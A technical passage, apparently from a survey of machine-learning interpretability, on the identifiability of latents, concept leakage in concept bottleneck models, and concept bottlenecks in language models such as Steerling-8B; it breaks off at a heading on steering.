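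$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 \Delta}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of latents, and the error is 1 minus the average correlation between true and learned latents. $\Delta$ measures how strongly the auxiliary variable changes the latents' distribution. It is the smallest divergence between the distributions for any two values of that variable. Halving the error should thus take four times as much data.

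Jiang's own experiments do not support this. With ten latents, raising the sample size from 500 to 10,000 should have cut the error by a factor of about 4.5, but in the best of 15 training configurations it fell by less than half a percent. The results are also inconsistent across experiments. In one experiment, 5,000 samples were enough to reduce the error for ten latents to 0.10. In another with the same sample size, number of latents and $\Delta$, the errors were between 0.53 and 0.65 and mostly grew with longer training.

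Jiang attributes the gap to optimisation, since the formula assumes an exact minimum and gradient descent stops short of one. Some evidence supports this, since the error did fall with more data, from 0.576 to 0.513, when training started near the true solution. A simpler possible explanation is that the latents may not have been identifiable, in which case extra data could not have helped. The auxiliary variable took only five values in the experiment on sample size. With ten latents, the variability condition requires 21 values, and even the weaker condition for time-contrastive learning requires 11. A positive $\Delta$ guarantees only that the five values are distinguishable, which is much weaker than either condition. For now, the formula is a poor guide to how many samples a real project needs.

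### Classifiers and next-word predictors

Most networks train on neither segments nor pairs, but the same algebra applies to them. An ordinary classifier or next-word predictor computes

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)^\top g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)^\top g(y')}} ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the last layer of activations and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for each label or word. Suppose a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, assigns exactly the same probabilities. Comparing the log-probability of each word $y$ with that of a fixed reference word $y_0$ gives

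$$f(x)^\top \big[g(y) - g(y_0)\big] = f'(x)^\top \big[g'(y) - g'(y_0)\big].$$

If the activations have $m$ dimensions and there are $m$ words whose difference vectors are linearly independent in each model, the $m$ equations for those words have the unique solution $f(x) = A f'(x)$, with the same invertible matrix $A$ for every input. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this in 2020 for a family of models that includes InfoNCE. This result underlies the statistical identifiability of next-word predictors, and it explains why a linear probe that works on one perfectly trained model has a counterpart that works on another.

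Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the result does not extend to structural identifiability. Time-contrastive learning trains an ordinary classifier to predict segment numbers, and Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner note that class labels can play the same role. If classes change the distribution of the latents in the way the theorem assumes, training on labels alone recovers functions of the latents up to a linear map. Reizinger and colleagues extended this argument to standard classification in an ICLR 2025 paper. The counting argument for segments also applies to classes, so a classifier with ten classes can identify at most nine latents this way.

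These results support a modest form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which linear probes can read properties from the last layer. They do not identify particular neurons or directions as the model's own units, because the linear map $A$ can mix them in any way. They also concern only which information the last layer holds, not how earlier layers computed it.

The result also requires two models to agree exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose outputs are arbitrarily close but whose activations stay different. In a two-dimensional example, four labels have output vectors of length 20 that point right, up, left and down, and every input has activations of length 1. One model places an input at an angle of 10 degrees and the other places it at −20 degrees. Both assign more than 99.999% probability to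 the label on the right, and the divergence between their predictions is below 0.00001. Each input can shift differently within its quarter of the circle, so the two models' activations need not be related by a linear map. Longer output vectors bring the divergence closer to zero without bringing the activations closer together.

The exact theorem avoids this because it uses the log-probabilities of labels that are almost never correct, and the usual measures of fit give these very little weight. Real training only gets close to the optimum, so the similarity of two trained models has to be measured, as Nelson and colleagues did for Pythia models.

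## Concept bottleneck models and concept leakage

Contrastive training can isolate a factor without identifying it, so someone still has to work out what each latent means. A *concept bottleneck model* instead starts with a labelled list of concepts. Training ties one latent to each concept, and the model predicts its final answer from these latents alone.

### Training and correcting the model

Researchers had tried this before neural networks took over image recognition, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave it its present form. A network $g$ maps an input $x$ to $k$ numbers, one per concept, and a much smaller network $f$ maps those numbers to the label. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer to $k$ units and add a concept loss to the task loss:

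$$\mathcal{L} = L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_C\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big).$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $c_j$ is the true value of concept $j$. There are three ways to train the two parts:

- Joint training minimises the whole sum at once, so the task loss also shapes the concept latents.
- Sequential training fits $g$ to the concept labels, freezes it, and then fits $f$ to the outputs of $g$.
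- Independent training also fits $g$ to the concept labels, but fits $f$ to the true concept values. The two parts meet only at test time.

The design lets a user correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can set that latent to "absent" and $f$ recomputes the diagnosis. This intervenes on the model's variable, not on the patient.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two data sets. One had 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts and an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. The other, known as CUB, had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing color.

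| Training | X-rays: typical error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concept loss | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the x-rays but lowered accuracy somewhat on the birds, where the drop was smallest with joint training. The error rate for concept labels on the birds was about 3% for the bottleneck's latents and 9% for linear probes on the unconstrained counterpart. So the concept loss changed what the network represented, rather than only labeling directions it would have learned anyway.

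Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained models gained the most from full correction, since their $f$ had learned from true values. But in a jointly trained model with a concept-loss weight of only 0.01, correcting every x-ray concept made the predictions slightly worse, which is unexpected if the latents mean what their names suggest.

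### One latent, two facts

Suppose a model must tell zebras from tigers using only the concept "striped". The true concept value is "yes" for every animal, so it cannot help. But suppose the latent outputs 0.90 for tigers and 0.99 for zebras. A user reads both as "yes", and the concept accuracy is 100%, but the difference between the two values encodes the label, which a user who looks only at the concept would miss. A linear classifier with the score $200\,(\hat c - 0.945)$ gives every tiger $-9$ and every zebra $+9$, and assigns each the correct label with a probability above 99.9%.

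Joint training rewards this. If the concept loss is $-\log \hat c$, it averages 0.058 over the two animals, compared with 0.010 if the latent always output 0.99. At the weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for the birds, the difference adds about 0.0005 to the total loss, while the task loss falls from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to almost zero.

Giving the concept loss more weight does not solve the leakage problem. The bird classifier of Koh and colleagues takes *logits* as input, the raw scores that a sigmoid function turns into probabilities. Logits of 10 and 12 both correspond to probabilities above 0.9999, so when a concept is present, the concept loss is nearly the same for both, but a linear classifier can easily distinguish them.

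Corrections also go wrong. A user who confirms the stripes by setting the latent to 0.99 turns every tiger into a zebra.

This is *concept leakage*. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines two forms of it in terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C_i$ be the true concept, $\hat C_i$ its latent and $Y$ the label. Leakage about the task occurs if $I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, and leakage between concepts occurs if $I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$ for some other concept $j$. With equal numbers of zebras and tigers, the true concept carries 0 bits about the label, while the latent carries 1 bit, which is enough to determine the label.

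### How much leaks in practice

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, retrained the x-ray model with one concept at a time. The true value of one of the ten concepts, used alone, predicts the arthritis grade with an error of 0.80. With only that concept, independent training gave an error of 0.79 and sequential training gave 0.75, but joint training gave 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The jointly trained latent was clearly encoding information about the grade beyond the concept's true value.

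Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which estimate the pixels that influence a latent. For the bird images, the "wing pattern" latent depended on the whole bird under both joint and independent training. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, the saliency methods may be at fault. Koh and colleagues had also given all birds of a species the same concept labels, so any visible clue to the species helps predict the wing pattern label.

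Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can persist even when the task has no influence on the concept latents. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. The second network reached 69% accuracy, while the true concept values allow only 50%.

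The first network was not trained to encode parity. But a predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it indicates roughly where the image lies relative to all the others, and the second network used that information.

Incomplete concept lists make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was the majority vote of three independent yes/no concepts, but the model received labels for only two of them. A classifier given only those two true concepts cannot exceed an AUC (the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one) of 0.875, because the third concept decides the label whenever the two disagree. A jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Adding a free latent for the missing concept did not help, because the latent did not consistently match that concept across runs.

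### A loss that limits what a latent can hold

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces these failures to the loss. The concept loss requires each latent to contain enough information to predict its concept, but nothing prevents the latent from containing more. A latent that encoded the entire image could still minimize the concept loss. Having few units in the layer doesn't prevent this, because a single real-valued unit can encode a lot of information.

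Their *minimal concept bottleneck model* adds a third term:

$$-\log q(y \mid z) \;-\; \beta \sum_j \log q(c_j \mid z_j) \;+\; \gamma \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big).$$

The first two terms are the task loss and the concept loss. The third is an *information bottleneck*, which penalises whatever the latent $z_j$ reveals about the input beyond the concept $c_j$. For yes/no concepts it takes a simple form. The encoder computes a number $f_j(x)$ and adds Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the target distribution is a Gaussian of the same width centred on $+3$ if the concept is present and $-3$ if it is absent. The divergence is then

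$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_j(x) \mp 3\big)^2 ,$$

with the minus sign for a concept that is present. Zebras and tigers would both be pulled towards 3. The noise matters as well, because without it a classifier with large weights could still amplify a tiny remaining gap.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known factors off the concept list. They trained one classifier to predict a missing factor from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the latents. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about the missing factors the latents removed, as a percentage, followed by task accuracy. MPI3D contains images of a robot arm holding simple objects, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes. The concept embedding model replaces each concept's single number with a vector.

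| Model | MPI3D: leakage / accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage / accuracy | Birds: leakage / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept loss | 35.0 / 100.0% | 19.8 / 72.1% | 3.8 / 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9% | 18.5 / 73.8% | 3.8 / 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 43.2 / 100.0% | 27.2 / 73.1% | 3.9 / 77.5% |
| Minimal, small $\gamma$ | 10.7 / 92.7% | 18.0 / 72.4% | 3.4 / 78.3% |
| Minimal, large $\gamma$ | 0.0 / 24.9% | 17.6 / 70.5% | 2.4 / 73.5% |

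On MPI3D, the penalty removed the leakage and most of the accuracy, so the ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect score came mostly from information outside its concepts. On CIFAR-10, even the large penalty barely changed the measured leakage. The method enforces a real bottleneck on simple generated images, but these results do not show that it does so on photographs.

The measure can also miss leakage. On a similar data set of colored shapes, measured leakage was only 2.5% with the small penalty, yet accuracy was 100%, compared with about 30% with the large penalty. The latents must therefore still have carried almost all the information about the label under the small penalty. The measure did not detect this because it covers only the factors missing from the list.

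Correcting concepts worked better in models trained with the penalty. In ordinary bottlenecks, the error sometimes rose as users corrected more concepts. Minimal models with a small or medium $\gamma$ gained the most from partial correction. On an animal data set where every model leaked little, the methods performed about equally.

### Hard concepts

A simpler remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. Outputs of 0.90 and 0.99 both become 1, so the information hidden in their difference is lost.

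The loss of accuracy from hard concepts depends on the concept list. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), hard concepts lowered accuracy from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and from 67.5% to 67.3% on the birds. Accuracy falls much further when the list omits something important. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests on MPI3D, two models with binary concepts reached only 24%, about the same as the minimal model with a large penalty.

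Park's own model recovers some accuracy by representing which concepts tend to occur together. It assigns each image a probability for each of several *latent classes*, or typical combinations of concepts, and treats the concepts as independent within a class. When a user corrects one concept, the class probabilities change, and so do the probabilities of the other concepts. Suppose two classes are equally likely, and black crowns and black throats each have probability 0.9 in one class and 0.1 in the other. A black throat then has probability 0.5. If a user reports a black crown, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first class to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

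On the birds, this model reached 72.4%. On CIFAR-100, going from one latent class to 200 raised accuracy from 35.8% to 40.2%, so the gain comes from modelling how concepts occur together. But the latent classes have no names, so a user has to interpret them from examples.

### Side channels and embeddings

Other designs deliberately let the extra information through. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Havasi and colleagues to keep the concepts hard and add a side channel for information they miss. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that a residual channel like this may also carry information about a named concept, so correcting that concept's latent no longer corrects everything the model uses. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise concludes that side channels improve accuracy but make models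 less interpretable and corrections less effective.

A concept embedding model gives each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes on a mixture weighted by the predicted probability. Both vectors depend on the image, so they can carry much more information than the concept. In the table above, this model leaked more than the network without concept loss on all three data sets, though barely more on the birds. It still usually responds well to corrections, because training randomly switches concepts to their true values and because switching vectors doesn't erase the extra information.

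Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues from such cases that leakage can be benign. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and no model can be accurate if it uses only concepts that do not determine the label. So the missing information has to get through somehow. He calls the leakage benign if the latents preserve what the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, he adds the task loss that the model incurs when all its concepts have their true values:

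$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

He tested this on the birds with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unlabelled latents and a strong $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ reached 73.3%, predicted the concepts about equally well, and improved more with corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the independent model, compared with 4.5 for two independent models with different seeds and 2.0 without this loss.

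This is good evidence that leakage doesn't always ruin corrections, but weaker evidence that the model's reasoning stays visible. The 26 points of extra accuracy come from information that the 22 concepts don't contain, and 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain the label either when its list of concepts is incomplete. That is true, but the label predictor in such a model at least uses only information that a user can see.

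He also applied $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ to a network with no concept loss, writing the true concept values into chosen neurons during training. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the chosen neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. A network can therefore respond well to corrections because it was trained with them, so a good response doesn't show that the network would have used those concepts without that training.

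### Captions as the bottleneck

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the concept latents with text. A frozen vision-language model writes several captions for each image, and a program removes class names and broader category terms. A language model, RoBERTa, then learns to predict the label from the captions alone. Its accuracy was 76.9% on the birds and 81.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 84.3% and 86.2% for a recent bottleneck that uses image features. The gap was wider on a set of flower photographs, at 84.2% against 99.2%.

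Cagliyan and colleagues describe the design as leakage-free by construction. The label predictor receives no image data, and the task loss cannot change the captions. But the digit experiment showed that leakage can occur even when the task loss doesn't influence the concepts. A captioning model that recognises a species may describe it in characteristic words that remain after a program deletes the species name, and RoBERTa could learn to identify the species from those words. RoBERTa is also a deep network, so readable captions don't make the step from caption to label interpretable.

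Corrections were tested on the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong. Inserting the top-ranked phrase for the true class into each caption raised accuracy on the birds from 41.7% to 55.5%. However, the phrases were ranked by how much deleting them lowered that class's score, so adding one was likely to help whether or not it described the image.

### Where the concept list comes from

Radiologists supplied the concepts for the x-rays, but expert labels are expensive and many tasks have no agreed vocabulary. Since 2023, researchers have often used a language model to generate the concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a typical procedure. A language model generates concepts for each class, and filters then remove phrases of more than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name, and near-duplicates. For CIFAR-100, filtering reduced the average number of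 concepts per class from 26 to 17.

A language model given only class names can list concepts that no photograph shows. Cagliyan and colleagues found a bird's breeding region on one such list. Lists written for the task also do not seem to make models more accurate than general lists written without reference to it. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), general lists gave higher accuracy than language-model lists on all four networks compared, for example 79.3% against 76.4%.

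Concepts can also come from the trained model's own features. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) fits a sparse autoencoder to the activations of a trained image classifier. A multimodal language model names each resulting latent and marks which training images show the concept. A new concept layer then learns from these annotations by sequential training. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) takes a similar approach with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.

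MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), a March news report on the first of these methods, says that the method was more accurate than other concept bottlenecks on tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions. The method uses only five concepts per prediction to limit leakage, but the researchers still consider leakage a problem to solve, and unconstrained models remain more accurate. If the sparse autoencoder finds real features, the list of concepts gives some information about what the original classifier represented. But the final predictions come from a new layer trained on a language model's annotations, so the explanations describe the new model rather than the original.

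### Lists of meaningless concepts

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works, separates the choice of concepts and their meanings from *grounding*, which is how a model detects those concepts in the data. It finds that earlier work mostly left this distinction implicit, which makes methods hard to compare. Task accuracy is a weak measure of either, as several controls with meaningless concepts show.

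Mahinpei and colleagues made up concepts by cutting the space of digit images with random planes and labeling each image by which side of each plane it fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, and a network with access to the pixels reached 99% accuracy.

| Random concepts | Rounded to 0 or 1 | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

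The gap between the columns is leakage. The middle column rises for a different reason, which is that knowing which side of many planes an image is on locates the image. A model can therefore predict well from hard concepts even if none of them means anything to a person.

The same happens with words. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared bird attributes from the language model GPT-3 with random English words. With 512 phrases, the random words classified the birds equally well, but with 64 they did far worse. Linear algebra suggests why. CLIP represents an image as a vector $v$, often with 512 or 768 entries, and its scores for a list of phrases are $s = Tv$, where each row of $T$ represents one phrase. If $T$ has as many linearly independent rows as $v$ has entries, $s$ determines $v$ completely. A linear classifier on the scores can then match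 any linear classifier on $v$, regardless of what the phrases mean. The choice of phrases has to matter only when the list is short. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes random phrases as a standard baseline.

Shuffling the concept labels is a stricter control, because shuffled labels carry no information about the image. Park reassigned the labels at random among the CIFAR-100 training images and retrained each model. The hard bottleneck's accuracy fell to 1%, which is chance. A *label-free* bottleneck, a widely used design that matches its concept latents to CLIP scores instead of human labels, reached 65.3% with shuffled scores and 64.8% with the real ones. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) had found the same contrast on toy data with uninformative concepts, where continuous latents scored high and hard ones fell to about 50%.

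The label-free method normally drops concepts that its latents cannot match well. Park had to switch off this filter because it would have removed every shuffled concept, so the method can detect nonsense labels. But its accuracy does not depend on the labels making sense, and so cannot be evidence that the method uses the concepts.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage without retraining the concept latents. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, then trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the latents of the least correlated concepts. If this classifier does better than one trained on the true values of the same concepts, the latents leak.

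Another check is to correct the model's concepts. When Park corrected 50 concepts on CIFAR-10, the hard bottleneck's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.3%, while the label-free model's fell from 86.7% to 77.8%. But label-free latents have no built-in values for "yes" and "no", so Park had to choose the corrected values, and a different choice might lower accuracy less.

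## Concept bottlenecks inside language models

The concept bottlenecks described so far mostly classify images, where a good list of concepts can nearly determine the label. A language model chooses each *token* (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of around 100,000, and no list of named concepts determines that choice. Bottlenecks that generate text therefore need a second channel to carry the information the list leaves out. The named concepts explain the output only to the extent that the model uses them rather than the second channel.

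### Adding a concept layer to a pretrained model

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, convert a pretrained language model into a concept bottleneck. For text classification, such as deciding whether a restaurant review is positive, the procedure has five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, scores each concept by its similarity to each training text.
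3. A correction step sets a score to zero if it is negative, or if the concept comes from the list for a different class than the text's own.
4. The language model and a new concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A linear layer with few nonzero weights learns to predict the class from the concept latents.

The correction step raised accuracy by one to five percentage points on four data sets. On Yelp reviews, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model. But the correction uses the class label, so it builds concept leakage into the training targets. A positive review that complains about the price gets a score of zero for "overpriced", because that concept is on the negative list. The concept layer has to encode the class as well as the concept to match such targets.

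The latents affect the output. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" latent, the model's classification of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as describing the place as overpriced.

For text generation, the concept layer sits next to an unsupervised layer in Llama 3 8B, and a linear output layer takes both as input. The output layer could therefore use only the unsupervised layer and ignore the concepts. To counter this, an adversary, which is a small classifier, is trained to predict the concepts from the unsupervised layer, while that layer is trained to make the classifier's predictions uninformative.

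The table compares models with and without the adversary. To steer a model, Sun and colleagues set one concept latent to 100 and the others to 0. They counted steering as successful if a separate classifier assigned the generated text to the chosen class.

| Data set (number of concepts) | Concept detection, without / with adversary | Successful steering, without / with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 96.8 / 96.4% | 57 / 82% |
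| Yelp reviews (2) | 98.3 / 98.6% | 69 / 95% |
| News topics (4) | 94.2 / 94.4% | 52 / 85% |
| Encyclopedia topics (14) | 99.3 / 99.2% | 21 / 76% |

The adversary hardly affected detection but had a large effect on steering. A latent can therefore track its concept almost perfectly while the output layer barely uses it.

Text from the steerable model was sometimes less fluent. On Yelp reviews, its perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts the text) was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues consider such differences harmless because incoherent text scores around 500. Gao and colleagues class the design as a hybrid because the unsupervised layer is a residual channel. The model has at most 14 concepts, all of them class labels from the data set, so the unsupervised layer has to supply nearly everything else that determines the words.

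### Labelling the training data of Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, took the idea much further by training Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with a concept bottleneck from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and its tests, all of which the company ran itself.

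Training such a model requires concept labels for an entire pretraining corpus. Guide Labs produced them with a pipeline called Atlas:

1. Mistral-Small, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, tagged 44 million short chunks of text with 10 to 15 free-form tags each.
2. A clustering program sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups by meaning. After removing incoherent groups, naming the rest with Mistral-Small and merging near-duplicates, Guide Labs had over 33,000 concepts.
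3. A much smaller model learned to assign these concepts to text and labelled about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

Mistral-Small also rated the labels on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). Concepts derived directly from its own tags averaged 3.50. The smaller model's labels on new text, the kind Steerling trained on, averaged 2.94, just below "moderately present". Humans rated small samples about 0.4 points higher than Mistral-Small did.

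Guide Labs also tested whether the concepts make sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw a list of words unusually common in chunks with that label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and no clear concept in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, while names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

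This is good evidence that Atlas usually gives sensible names to patterns in the text. But the annotators never saw anything from Steerling, so the study cannot show that the model's latents match those names.

### An exact split with a residual

Steerling is a *diffusion* language model, which means it learns to fill in tokens hidden by a random mask. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block in any order. For each position, the main network, or backbone, computes a hidden state $h$ with 4,096 entries. An output matrix $W$ turns $h$ into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

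The concept module sits between the two. It gives each of 33,732 known concepts an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$. It does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels, with activations $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$. The module then computes

$$\hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u ,$$

and passes the sum $\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$ to the output matrix. Since that step is linear, the logit of token $y$ splits into three parts:

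$$\ell_y = a_y + b_y + r_y, \qquad a_y = W_y \cdot \hat k, \quad b_y = W_y \cdot \hat u, \quad r_y = W_y \cdot \varepsilon .$$

Here $W_y$ is the row of $W$ for token $y$. The known part $a_y$ is a sum with one term, $k_i \,(W_y \cdot K_i)$, for each known concept.

The split is exact because the residual $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever is left over. Substituting its definition gives $\bar h = h$, so the finished model's output matrix receives the same vector as it would without the module. We could split any network's hidden state just as exactly into arbitrary vectors and a residual, so exactness doesn't show how much the concepts matter. That depends on how training divides the information used for prediction among the three parts.

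Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version with no residual, which passes on only $\hat k + \hat u$, and reports learning curves that almost overlap with those of ordinary models. Madsen and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance when they removed the residual from a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense with a chance level of 25%, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the residual.

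Compression may explain part of this drawback. To save memory, the module builds all 101,196 unknown vectors from 256 shared directions, so $\hat u$ cannot capture most of what the known concepts leave out. With uncompressed vectors, the two concept parts together accounted for about 90% of the logits instead of 80%, by the measure discussed below.

### The four losses

Madsen and colleagues add four losses with equal weight:

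$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal L_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal L_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal L_{\text{indep}} .$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which measures how well the model predicts the masked tokens from $\bar h$.

$\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}$ compares the known activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the loss first combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at the masked positions $t$ into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

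$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}) .$$

With activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at three positions, this is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 \approx 0.84$. One strong activation anywhere in the chunk is enough to make the result high, so the model cannot learn from the labels which words express the concept. The formula also treats every missing label as a sign that the concept is absent, although Atlas only marks concepts as present and leaves the rest undecided.

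The reconstruction loss $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared distance between $\hat u$ and $h - \hat k^*$, where $\hat k^*$ is the known part computed from the labels instead of the predictions. The unknown concepts learn to rebuild everything that the labelled concepts leave out. If both parts match their targets, the residual is zero.

The term $\mathcal L_{\text{indep}}$ penalises covariance between the entries of $\hat k$ and those of $\hat u$, to keep the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. Covariance measures only linear dependence. For example, if a known concept takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and an unknown concept is its square, their covariance is zero, even though the first determines the second. Madsen and colleagues argue that linear independence is the relevant property because the logits are linear in both $\hat k$ and $\hat u$.

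During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses update only the part of the module that computes the unknown concepts. They fit these concepts to the backbone's activations without changing the activations, much as training a sparse autoencoder does. After later training, the model uses at most 128 unknown concepts per token, similar to a sparse code. People still have to work out what the unknown concepts mean.

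### Teacher forcing against leakage

The language-modelling loss can push the known activations to encode more than their concepts, just as joint training did in image models. Steerling's training counters this with *teacher forcing*, which sometimes replaces the predicted $\hat k$ with the label-based $\hat k^*$. The probability starts at 1, falls to 0.5 during pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, and falls to 0 during mid-training on another 150 billion tokens.

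Madsen and colleagues tested this schedule on the smaller model using a score called *known concept alignment*. For each concept, Mistral-Small rates from 1 to 5 how well the concept's name matches the tokens whose logits the vector $K_i$ raises most. Alignment rose to about 3.7 when teacher forcing stayed at 0.5, but stalled near 2.6 when it fell to 0. Language ability did not differ between the two. Teacher forcing therefore seems to tie the concept vectors to their names.

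However, alignment depends only on the vectors and not on the activations, where leakage occurs. Mid-training also ends with the model using only its own predicted activations, a condition under which leakage can arise. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics measures how much an activation reveals beyond its concept.

Teacher forcing for the unknown part replaces $\hat u$ with $h - \hat k^*$. The replacements for the known and unknown parts add up to $h$, so when training uses both at once, there is no bottleneck between the backbone and the output.

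### How much the named concepts contribute

One of the paper's five conditions for inherent interpretability is that concepts account for a large enough share of each prediction. Its measure of this share is called *concept contribution*. With $a_y$, $b_y$ and $r_y$ again standing for the known, unknown and residual parts of the logit, it is

$$\frac{|a_y| + |b_y|}{|a_y| + |b_y| + |r_y|} .$$

Suppose the known concepts contribute 2.5 to a logit, the unknown concepts 1.0 and the residual 0.5. The logit is 4.0, and the concept contribution, which counts both known and unknown concepts, is $3.5/4.0 = 0.875$. The known concepts alone supply $2.5/4.0 = 0.625$ of the logit. If the known concepts supplied 0.1 and the unknown concepts 3.4, the concept contribution would still be 0.875.

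Steerling's measured concept contribution was 0.851 after pretraining, 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after instruction tuning. The paper gives no separate figure for the known concepts, so we cannot tell from these numbers how much of a typical prediction a user can explain in named terms.

The concept contribution can also be high when the residual determines which word is more likely. A model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose the concepts add 3.5 to the logits of both "cat" and "dog", while the residual adds 0.5 to "cat" and subtracts 0.5 from "dog". The logits are then 4.0 and 3.0, which makes "cat" about 2.7 times as likely as "dog". This difference comes entirely from the residual, yet the concept contribution is 0.875 for both words.

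Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is similarly hard to interpret because it is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In the held-out test of the Atlas labelling model, a chunk had about eight labels. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

### Steering

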